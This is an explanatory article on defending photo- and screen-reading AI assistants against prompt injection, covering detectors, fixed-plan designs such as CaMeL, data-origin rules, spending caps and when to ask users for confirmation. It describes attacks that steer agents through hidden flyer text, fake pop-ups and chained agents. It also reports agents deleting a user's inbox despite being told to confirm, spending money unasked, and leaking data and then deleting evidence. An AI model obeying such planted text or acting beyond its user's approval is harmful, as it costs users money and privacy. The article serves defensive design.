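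The newest models do much better than that against attacks written in advance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then tested attackers that could adjust their text after seeing how the model responded. The most resistant model withstood the attacker in 87% of cases when the attacker had 150 tries, and in 66% at the largest budget.

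Those attacks asked for harmless but irrelevant tool calls, such as logging a health reading. A model might resist harmful requests more often, because it could refuse them for looking dangerous. The team also switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside its Gemini models. A stranger with a flyer would get far fewer tries than the team did.

### Detectors

A detector is separate software that inspects content before the model acts on it. Du, Fang and colleagues built one that makes two checks on web screenshots (*SnapGuard*, April 2026).

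The first check measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image. If ‖∇*x*‖ is the strength of the change in brightness at a pixel, and E is the average over all pixels, the score is the variance:

φ(*x*) = E[‖∇*x*‖²] − (E[‖∇*x*‖])²

An ordinary web page mixes text, pictures and blank space, and two harmless examples scored about 17,000. Two malicious images scored 457 and 2,672. Du and colleagues set the threshold at 4,450, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of harmless images.

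In its second check, SnapGuard looks for suspicious wording. It extracts the text twice, from the original image and from a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can expose pale text on a white background. It then searches for password requests, invitations to click and instructions for the agent to override its task.

SnapGuard had an average detection rate of 66% on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack, and an average false-alarm rate of 9% on 948 harmless images. It detected 82% of one set of fake pop-ups, messages and emails, but only 13% of screenshots with subtly altered product pictures. GPT-4o, given the same task, detected 55% with no false alarms, but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for SnapGuard.

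A 9% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if attacks are rare. If one photo in 1,000 contains an attack, SnapGuard would raise about 90 false alarms per 1,000 photos and, on average, less than one correct alarm, so more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong.

SnapGuard might do worse on camera photos. Blur smooths edges, which lowers the first score, and a legitimate flyer that says "visit our site to book" could match the patterns in the second check. Du and colleagues found that SnapGuard still worked on screenshots with added noise, but that noise changes an image much less than photographing paper in a dim café does.

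A detector can also block text that the user needs, such as "reply by email" on a flyer. In Li and colleagues' test, two of the three detectors often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 10% with one detector and to zero with the other.

Attackers who know about a detector can work around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks got past every detector tested, even when several ran together. The paper still recommends detectors as a partial defence because they are easy to add and they block some unsophisticated attacks.

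*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with agents that use websites. The attacks used pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, with the malicious link in the page's code, which a screenshot doesn't show. An AI model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. Across 21 combinations of agent type and defence, the agents completed the attacker's goal about 92% of the time on average. SnapGuard was among the defences studied.

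### Access to apps and private data

Ordinary code can block a tool call regardless of what the model has read. On Android, an app needs a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS before it can find or run the functions that other apps offer through Google's AppFunctions system. This stops an unapproved app from placing orders through a shopping app's functions, but it doesn't protect against an assistant that already has the permission and is misled by a flyer.

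A tighter limit gives the assistant only the tools that the current request needs. One defence in Li and colleagues' test, Tool Filter, selects these tools at the start. With GPT-4o it cut the attack success rate from 38% to 4%, but the agent completed only 8% of the tasks because the filter had removed tools it needed later. Li and colleagues designed every task so that the agent would have to change its plan along the way. A request to email a flyer doesn't require that, so the filter should reduce task completion much less there.

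Even then, an attacker who wants the assistant to send an email needs only the email tool. Separating sending from reading helps, because an assistant that can send messages but can't open the inbox can't forward old messages to a stranger.

Redaction removes private data before the model receives it, so the model can't leak it. Apple suggests replacing personal details in past orders with a placeholder. But an assistant sometimes has to send private data. For those cases, Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, give the model a reference number and a short summary, such as an invoice's amount and due date. The executor retrieves the real invoice only when it carries out an approved action. In their test, private data leaked in 16 of 496 attack scenarios, compared with 466 without a defence.

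This protection depends on software recognizing which data is private. That is easier with a labelled database field than with a photo, where a bank card may be lying next to the flyer. The summary also reveals some of what it describes.

### Spending caps and approved recipients

Apple's framework for building agents lets a developer run a check after the model writes a tool call and before the tool runs. If the check raises an error, the tool doesn't run. This is a good place to enforce a spending cap or a list of approved recipients.

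The executor needs a limit on the day's total as well as a cap on each order, because a hostile picture that triggers *n* orders under a cap of *c* could cost the user up to *n* × *c*. It should check the cap against the shop's final price, including delivery, because planted text could change a price supplied by the model. The cap limits the loss from a wrong order but doesn't block one that costs less than the cap.

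A recipient list might allow messages only to people in the user's contacts. This would block a message to a stranger that planted text told the assistant to send, but it would also block a user's legitimate request to email a flyer to an organiser they have never met. The list also wouldn't stop a message to the wrong friend. And if the assistant can save new contacts from photos, an attacker could use a flyer to get an address added to the list in one request, then have the assistant send a message to it in the next.

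The executor also has to make sure the recipient doesn't change after a check. SecureClaw ties each approval to the exact request, including the recipient, and refuses to run the request if anything in it changes. It blocked all 25 attempts to tamper with or misuse an approval. Ma and Schmid also ran it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, where 4 of 629 attacks succeeded. In three of those, the action was of a permitted type but the attacker had chosen its target. Tying the approval to the request doesn't prevent this, because the request can already contain the wrong address when it is approved.

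### Making the plan before reading the flyer

A more thorough approach is to decide the assistant's actions before any model reads the untrusted content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers, some from IBM, Google and Microsoft, that describes several similarly cautious designs. These designs make the assistant safer by restricting which tasks it can perform.

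The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work. A planning model receives the user's request, but not the untrusted content, and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns only the values the program requests. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.

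CaMeL handles text, but the second model could equally be one that accepts images. Suppose a user photographs a flyer and says, "Email this flyer to the organiser." The planning model knows that there is a photo but never receives it. It might write:

```
address = read_photo(photo, "organiser's email address")
send_email(address, "Flyer", photo)
```

Now suppose the flyer also contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to text a certain number. The reading model may be fooled, but it has no tools, so the most it can do is return a wrong value for the address. The program contains one email and no text message. This blocks action poisoning. In the formula for tool calls, the photo *x* drops out of the first factor:

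P(*f*, *a* | *x*, *q*) = P(*f* | *q*) × P(*a* | *f*, *x*, *q*)

The choice of function *f* now depends only on the request *q*, but the arguments *a* still depend on the photo, so data poisoning is still possible. For example, a false address on the flyer goes into the email.

The plan also has to be specific. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call, so an attacker could still choose the action through text in the file. A user who photographs a flyer and says "do what this says" would risk the same result.

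### Tracking where the address came from

CaMeL deals with the false address by attaching a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against its rules and allows or refuses the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues use four labels: trusted, user, untrusted, and one for anything that the reading model produced. A value made from several others takes the least trusted label among them. In their example, much like the flyer, a program asks the reading model to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and then messages that address. One of their rules forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient. Another covers payments:

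AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every possible run", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. CaMeL applies its rules while the program runs, whereas CaMeLoT can check rules like this one beforehand, so a rejected plan leaves nothing half done.

In the flyer example, a rule against untrusted recipients would stop the email to the fraudster, but also one to the real organiser, because the rule depends on where the address came from and not on whether it is correct. Nearly every useful request to a photo assistant takes something from the photo, so a rule against all such values would make the assistant almost useless. The rules therefore have to depend on what each value is used for. An assistant can reasonably take "pineapple" from a photo and still refuse to take a delivery address or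 a payment amount from one.

A rule can also depend on what the message contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids emailing private data to anyone not authorized to read it. The assistant could then send the flyer to the address printed on it, since a fraudster would learn little apart from the user's email address, but it couldn't send the user's calendar there. If a rule blocks a legitimate request, the assistant can still ask the user to approve the address.

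Tracking can fail if the software that does it has errors. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that in CaMeL's own code, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value count as trusted.

### What the protection costs

Three comparisons show how much useful work these defences prevent. Ma and Schmid reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, *The LLMbda Calculus* reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Li and colleagues included it in AgentDyn.

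| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 198 of 629 | 68 of 97 |
| AgentDojo | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Banking tasks (GPT-5.2) | CaMeL, fixed plan only | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Banking tasks (GPT-5.2) | CaMeL, with rules on data | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking tasks (GPT-5.2) | Randori | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |
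| AgentDyn (GPT-4o) | None | 38% | 53% |
| AgentDyn (GPT-4o) | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

On the banking tasks, most of the protection came from the fixed plan. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that the plan would normally never contain. Without the rules on data, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 attacked runs across the two models in the rerun. Adding those rules could therefore stop few further attacks, and it cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

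Photo assistants still need such rules. The benchmark's attacks are malicious prompts, but a flyer with a false address can mislead an assistant without one.

Randori, the agent presented in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tries to recover the lost tasks by letting the planning model approve the use of a particular untrusted value when the user's request calls for it. The model does this before the value can influence it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file whose contents an attacker had replaced. The flyer with the false address is the same kind of attack, as was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation. CaMeL's developers regarded that attack as outside what the system is meant to prevent.

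CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn because each one required the agent to change its plan after reading something. Li and colleagues had also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out one workaround. The tasks averaged about seven steps. Emailing a flyer takes two predictable steps, so a fixed plan should suit short photo requests much better than this result suggests.

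### Agents that read screens

A screen agent normally examines each new screen before deciding where to tap, so a fixed plan seems to suit it poorly. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out every branch in advance. The program might look for a cookie notice, close it if there is one, and otherwise go on to the search box. A separate model examines the screen and supplies the information the program needs. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

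They tested the design on desktop computer tasks, not phones, and report that it kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting the best of five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to a user who wants groceries ordered, because the assistant gets only one attempt.

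An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan said to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, which stopped the trick in one type of advertisement but not in another. They also tried using a second model to tell fake notices from real ones, but it had trouble doing this without disrupting legitimate tasks.

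Rules about where a value came from are also harder to apply here, because a tap has no labelled recipient to check. In Google's brochure example, the photo might supply only a search phrase, which a fixed plan could easily handle. But the plan would need all the branches for the Expedia pages that follow. Google has promised new Android safeguards against prompt injection, similar to those in Chrome, but has not said whether they include a fixed plan.

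The protection can also fail when one assistant passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first two agents handled an attacker's instruction in the database as untrusted data. But the second included it in a sentence addressed to the third, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

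A phone assistant that reads a flyer and then writes a request to an email app's own AI could make the same mistake. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. In their larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with their method. The method also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

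## When should the assistant ask first?

An assistant that never asks before acting will eventually buy the wrong thing, but asking before every action wastes the user's time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treated the choice as a calculation. Its test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in between, and drafted the appointment if it was high.

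LookOut switched from one option to the next at points that depended on how much each outcome was worth to the user. For example, an interruption is worse for someone deep in other work, so LookOut should require a higher level of confidence before acting in that case.

A user who has just taken a photo and made a request clearly wants something, so doing nothing is rarely the best option. That leaves asking or acting, and a simplified rule needs only four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *c* the cost of asking, and *d* the share of wrong actions that the user catches when asked. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the user pays *c* every time but suffers the loss only when the action is wrong and they miss the mistake, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*.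 Asking is cheaper when:

*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

### A grocery order and a timer

Suppose an assistant gets 94% of grocery orders right, as in the earlier made-up example, and a wrong order costs $30. Users catch half of the wrong orders when asked, and each question costs 10 cents of their time. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.06 × $30 = $0.90 per order, nine times what it costs. If a wrong timer costs only 50 cents and nothing else changes, asking prevents an average loss of 1.5 cents, which is less than the 10 cents it costs, so the assistant should set the timer without asking.

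Ten cents is a fairly high estimate of what a question costs the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated assistant. Those who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 questions, or about eight seconds each. At ten cents a question, that values their time at about $45 an hour. At $20 an hour, a question would cost about 4 cents, and asking about the timer still wouldn't be worthwhile.

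With the original numbers, the assistant should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $3.33. Rearranging the rule shows how accurate it must be to skip the question:

*p* > 1 − *c* / (*dL*)

For the $30 order, that is 99.3%, so a better model won't quickly remove the need to ask before a purchase. The result also depends on *d*, the share of wrong orders that users catch. If they catch only 5%, asking prevents a loss of 9 cents, which is less than asking costs.

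The 94% is an average across photos, and the rule works better with a figure for each photo. If a dim photo lowers the share of correct orders to 72%, asking prevents an average loss of $4.20. That figure is hard to get because a model's stated confidence can stay high when its accuracy drops sharply.

An unsure assistant can also do part of the task and leave the rest to the user. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time for a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user continue. Horvitz preferred a smaller, correct step to a bold guess that the user has to undo. Similarly, a shopping assistant that can't tell which rice is in a photo could open the shop's list of rice and let the user choose.

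### Checks during a longer task

The rule covers one decision, but a screen agent makes many before it reaches the checkout. If each of ten steps is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence is right 74% of the time. An assistant that asks only at the end may already have done a lot of wasted work.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates where to place checks so that the user spends the least time overall. When a check reveals a mistake, the user must find the first wrong step and explain the correction, and the agent then redoes everything from there. With more checks, the user confirms more often but spends less time searching for mistakes, and the agent has less to redo. In a simulation with 48 people, 39 preferred checks placed this way to a single check at the end, and the tasks took 13.5% less time.

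In Google's brochure example, a good place for an extra check would be just after the agent turns the photo into a search phrase, because a wrong phrase spoils every later step. However, the calculation measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. The agent can't unsend a message, so any action that can't be undone needs its own check first.

### An attacker chooses the mistake

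The ask-or-act rule treats mistakes as accidents. Suppose that 99% of an assistant's text messages are right and that a wrong one costs $5 on average. With the same *c* and *d* as before, asking prevents an average loss of 2.5 cents per message, so the assistant sends messages without asking. This gives an attacker a good reason to use messages. When an attack succeeds, the message is almost certainly wrong, and the attacker can choose one that does far more than $5 of damage, perhaps by including private data.

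Suppose that successful attacks cost $1,000 each and occur in one request in 10,000. They add 0.5 × 0.0001 × $1,000 = 5 cents to the value of asking, bringing it to 7.5 cents. That is still less than 10 cents, so the assistant keeps sending messages without asking. The error rate depends partly on this policy, because attackers target the actions the assistant takes without asking and have good reason to repeat an attack that keeps working. If attacks rose to one request in 1,000, they alone would add 50 cents. The average would eventually justify asking, but only after many people had lost money.

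A more sophisticated guarantee can fail in the same way. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built a safeguard for phone screen agents in which the user sets a harm budget α, such as 1%. One model gives each proposed action a risk score. The software then uses *n* past actions, each labelled harmful or harmless, to find the highest cutoff τ that satisfies:

(harmful past actions with scores up to τ + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

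With 999 past actions and a budget of 1%, at most nine harmful actions may score at or below the cutoff. The agent automatically carries out new actions that score in that range. Actions that score above the cutoff go to another model, which can ask the user, have the agent reconsider or stop the task.

On average, no more than 1% of proposed actions should then be both harmful and automatic. If the agent runs only half of the proposed actions automatically, up to 2% of those it runs could be harmful. The guarantee holds only if new actions resemble past ones. Feng and colleagues' method can adjust for a different mix of apps or languages, but an attacker searches for harmful actions that get low scores. The guarantee also counts a small wrong purchase the same as a leaked private message.

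For costly actions, a designer should therefore consider the worst that the action could do, as well as its average result.

### How Apple decides when Siri asks

An app offers an action to Siri by adopting a schema, Apple's standard definition of a type of action, such as deleting photos or creating a timer. Apple attaches risk information to each schema based on the action's side effects. For example, deleting photos is destructive, while other actions may send data out or change content the user shares with others. The app's action inherits this information from the schema, so the developer doesn't have to add it.

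The alternative is to have a model work out the side effects. Yan built a prototype that does this from each tool's description. In a test on 120 tools, a rule banning a category of action would have missed 14% of the tools in that category.

When Siri chooses an action, the phone evaluates the risk before the app receives anything. The evaluation is based on the schema's side effects and the current state of the system. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm. If the user declines, the action does not run.

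The side effects roughly correspond to *L* in the ask-or-act rule, and the system's state can indicate how likely the action is to be wrong. Apple didn't explain in its developer session what that state includes. An obvious candidate is whether the model has just processed outside content, such as a photographed flyer.

In Apple's example, a timer's label can carry planted text into a later request. The 50 cents in the earlier calculation covers only the timer's direct cost, which is too small to justify asking the user. It leaves out whatever the planted text might then cause. Asking about every timer would be tiresome, so Apple uses the state of the system to decide when a timer needs confirmation.

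Apple says risky actions are "more likely" to trigger a confirmation but does not guarantee one. Developers who want more certainty can configure confirmations for particular situations, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a short answer on its developer forum.

Siri also works on a locked phone, which helps people whose hands are full but could also let a thief use it. Each schema therefore has a default rule about whether the user must unlock the phone before the action runs. Developers can make the rule stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the app won't build, and the error message includes the minimum that Apple allows. Unlocking gives some assurance about who is using the phone, but it doesn't protect an owner whose assistant has followed malicious instructions on a flyer.

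Developers who build their own agents with Apple's framework have to add the confirmation questions themselves, in `onToolCall`, a check that runs before each tool call. In Apple's example, a tea app's agent can order tea and post to a public feed. If the tool's name matches `orderTeaTool`, the app asks the user first and blocks the order if the user refuses.

Apple's sample still lets every other tool run without asking the user, including the one that posts to the public feed, although Apple warns in the same session that this tool could leak private information. A safer version would list the tools that may run without approval and ask before using any other, so that any tool added later would require approval by default. The sample also uses a placeholder for the question, which a developer would have to replace with one showing the tea, the quantity and the price.

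### Four policies for the same requests

Asking according to risk, as Apple does, is one of several reasonable policies. An assistant could also always ask before it spends money or sends a message. It could ask once and remember the answer, or have the user approve a budget or a plan in advance. The policies would treat the same four requests differently:

| Request | Always ask before money or messages | Ask according to risk | Ask once and remember | Approve a budget or plan |
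|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's $25 grocery order | Asks | Asks if the likely loss is large enough | Runs if the user approved the same order before | Runs if the budget covers it |
| Text a friend about a photo | Asks | May run | Runs if the user has approved texts to that friend | Runs if the plan names the friend |
| Email the address on a flyer | Asks | Asks if it treats the address as risky | Asks, unless an earlier approval covered all email | Asks, unless the plan allows any address on the flyer |
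| Set a timer | Runs | Usually runs | Runs after the first approval | Runs if the plan includes it |

### Always asking before money or messages

A fixed rule about when to ask is easy for users to learn, and an attacker can't stop the assistant from asking by making an action look safe. Many people also choose to be asked. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants set their own rules for the assistant. Of these, 31 chose "ask" for spending money, and the same number chose it for sending or publishing information.

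Leaving the decision to the model is less reliable. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios about files, calendars, messages and purchases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite recommended asking the user 47.5% of the time when it judged a proposed action, but asked only 4.2% of the time when it carried out the same tasks with tools. All ten models asked less often when acting, but the cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on the models' judgments, which is worrying for an assistant that sends messages.

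The three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time when given an explicit written rule. That is good evidence for fixed rules, but putting the rule in the executor's code is safer. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox.

Constant confirmation is more of a problem for messages than for purchases. Critics argue that it tires people, who then approve things without reading them. This objection is weak for purchases, since a household that orders groceries twice a week would get two questions a week. But someone who sends 30 messages a day through an assistant would spend about four minutes a day on confirmations, at eight seconds each.

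Hands-free use is the other difficulty. Users don't have to tap to confirm, though. LookOut had a mode that asked its questions aloud and accepted spoken answers such as "yes" or "sure". A person who has just taken a photo with a phone is usually holding it and looking at it anyway. Confirmation is harder on smart glasses, because a spoken question can include a price and a recipient but not a picture of the product.

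A fixed rule is also harder to apply to a screen agent, whose taps have no labels. In Feng and colleagues' test, a screen agent with hand-written triggers had a harm rate of 24% and interrupted users unnecessarily at a rate of 46%. They attribute these results to triggers that don't carry over when screen layouts change. The same agent had a harm rate of 3.6% without triggers. Blocking some actions shouldn't add harm, so part of the difference may come from how they calculated the rate.

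### Asking according to risk

A risk-based policy is attractive because it asks the user only about the actions that need approval. Yan also tested an automated reviewer, a language model that examined the 18 actions in advance. It let eight run and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Participants therefore had just over half as many questions to answer. The test covered only one scripted day and included no attacker.

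CORA's results are more mixed. It intervened unnecessarily at a rate of 0.4% in 150 ordinary phone tasks and 19% in 150 tasks designed around harmful actions. It made the right decision about intervening in 80% of the harmful tasks, compared with 44% for the unguarded agent, but its harm rate on them was slightly higher, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%.

Users may find it hard to tell when an assistant will ask first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer either frequent questions or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. In one case, Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set it to "Needs approval". A draft does little harm, but a user who believes that every action waits for approval may stop paying attention.

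Designers can answer much of this objection by letting the risk score add questions but never remove them. Purchases and messages to new recipients would always need approval, and the score could trigger a question about any other action. Apple already applies this principle to unlocking, where developers can only tighten the rules.

The risk check also needs a clear definition of what the user has authorized. *MobileGrail* (2026) presents a small safety model for phones that checks each action of a screen agent. Under its instructions, everything on the screen is evidence and never permission, so a pop-up that says "the user has approved this payment" doesn't authorize it. But a source the user has pointed to, such as a flyer, may supply a missing detail, so a fraudster's address on the flyer could still pass the check.

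### Asking once and remembering

An assistant can remember a user's answer for routine tasks. Someone who photographs an empty coffee tin every Friday and orders the same coffee shouldn't have to approve it every time. An assistant can also predict answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that an assistant trained to predict people's permission choices could substantially reduce the number of questions. It would still need to ask when its confidence was low.

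An approval given in one situation may not fit the next. A user who approves a $6 coffee hasn't agreed to a $60 order from the same café, and permission to email a friend doesn't cover emailing a stranger whose address is on a poster. Michael and Roesner raise this objection to two of the 21 research systems they reviewed. Both learn from users' decisions but give users no way to prevent or reverse that learning. Only six of the 21 clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later.

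An assistant can avoid most of this trouble if it saves the shop, item, quantity, recipient and maximum price with each approval. If it misreads the coffee tin as a different brand, the order no longer matches the approval, and it has to ask. But such narrow approvals prevent few questions when each photo shows something new.

### Approving a budget or a plan

Before cooking, a user could approve up to $40 of groceries from one shop, then photograph empty packets to reorder them without answering more questions. This keeps automatic ordering fast and limits what an attacker can spend. Approvals can also cover data. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can type a sentence granting access to July's calendar, and a model turns it into a formal permission. The system can also infer permissions from a plan. Either way, the user can review and edit the permissions before they apply.

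Setting rules in advance means deciding before knowing the details, which people seem reluctant to do. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They answered 10.9 questions on average, compared with 18 for people who approved every action. But five of the 18 actions ran automatically because they fell outside the four categories, so the participants' rules saved them only about two questions. Counting the time they spent setting the rules, they didn't reliably save time.

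The group with standing rules also blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the task, by about 20 percentage points, mostly because participants approved those actions when asked. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, which may explain part of the difference. A budget could work better than these rules, since agreeing to $40 of groceries commits the user to much less than allowing all spending.

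A spending limit also works only if the software compares it with the right number. *Janus* (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent handled loan requests under a fixed limit. In two sets of tests, the limit stopped all 20 and all 21 loans for which the model declared an amount over the limit, while a reviewer that always said yes let them through. But the system paid four loans in one set and three in the other because the model had understated the amount. A shopping executor avoids this error if it checks the budget against the shop's final price.

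## Do people catch the mistake when they are asked?

A confirmation step prevents a mistake only if the assistant asks and the user then notices that something is wrong. Let *r* be the share of wrong actions for which the assistant asks, and *d* the share of those that the user catches. Then:

share of wrong actions stopped = *r* × *d*

The earlier calculations for the grocery order assumed that the assistant always asks and that users catch half of the mistakes. Both assumptions look optimistic. In experiments with AI agents, people have stopped from 14% to 76% of the bad actions they were asked to approve, and at least one agent has spent its user's money without asking.

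### How people learn to approve without reading

An assistant that gets 94% of orders right asks its user to approve about 16 correct orders for every wrong one. A user who taps "approve" without reading therefore saves a few seconds and is nearly always right. People respond less and less to a repeated signal when nothing bad follows from ignoring it, which psychologists call habituation. A more accurate assistant makes this worse, because at 99% accuracy the user sees 99 correct orders for each wrong one and has even less reason to keep reading.

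Most phone users ignored such screens long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Android listed the permissions an app requested when the user installed it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

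An order names a product and a price, so it is easier to judge than a permission, which describes what an app might do. These figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for a grocery confirmation, but they do show that most people can get past a screen without taking in what it says.

The best usage data on AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which edits files and runs commands. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in an earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, yet they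 suggest that people read a dialog when it contains a decision they care about.

Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain what a command would do contributed to 31.

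An assistant that learns from past approvals should treat them with caution. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust.

Programmers may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. A household that only orders groceries would see far fewer, so fatigue should set in much more slowly. But people may still bring a habit of quick approval from other dialogs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought because the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

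### What people catch in experiments

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

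The experiment is good evidence that frequent technical prompts fail, but weak evidence about an occasional question that includes a price. Its rates may not apply to phone orders, because a shell command is much harder to read than "two pineapples, $9". The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

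Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant is closer to ordering through a phone assistant. It excluded people who work in the software industry, and its prompts described everyday purchases and messages in plain language, with the amount or recipient. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. About a third approved a $12 travel insurance policy or a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. A public post saying the user was travelling was approved by 21%, while 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

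That gives a *d* of about 60%, although the money was imaginary and some participants may simply have liked the idea of insurance. The figure could be too high for misread photos, because a phone number with one wrong digit is harder to notice than an unrequested lounge pass. When asked, these participants also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required.

People do even worse when they have to notice a problem unprompted. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three tasks each with an agent under attack. In one task, a travel agent inflated a competitor's price. In another, an email agent leaked private information and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% had noticed something. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that stopped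 the work until the user responded raised it to 25%.

Those percentages measure awareness, not refusals, so they can't be used as values for *d*. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes (about 100 each in one place, but 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the differences between the three warnings are hard to judge. Participants had to use a desktop or laptop rather than a phone. Even so, three quarters of the people who got the interrupting alert noticed nothing odd. Such an alert can appear only if software has already flagged the agent's output as suspicious.

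*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence. In the study, 22 people used imitation shopping, social media and video sites with manipulative designs, sometimes alone and sometimes while watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. When the agent asked them to confirm, for example before an order, they almost always examined what it was doing. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, everyone supervising the agent avoided buying it, compared with 70% of those shopping alone. Supervisors did better than people acting alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally well in four and worse in two.

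Supervising the agent also narrowed participants' attention to whatever it had picked. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Someone asked to approve a bag of rice may likewise check the price but not whether it is the rice in the photo. The session lasted one hour, so habituation had little time to develop.

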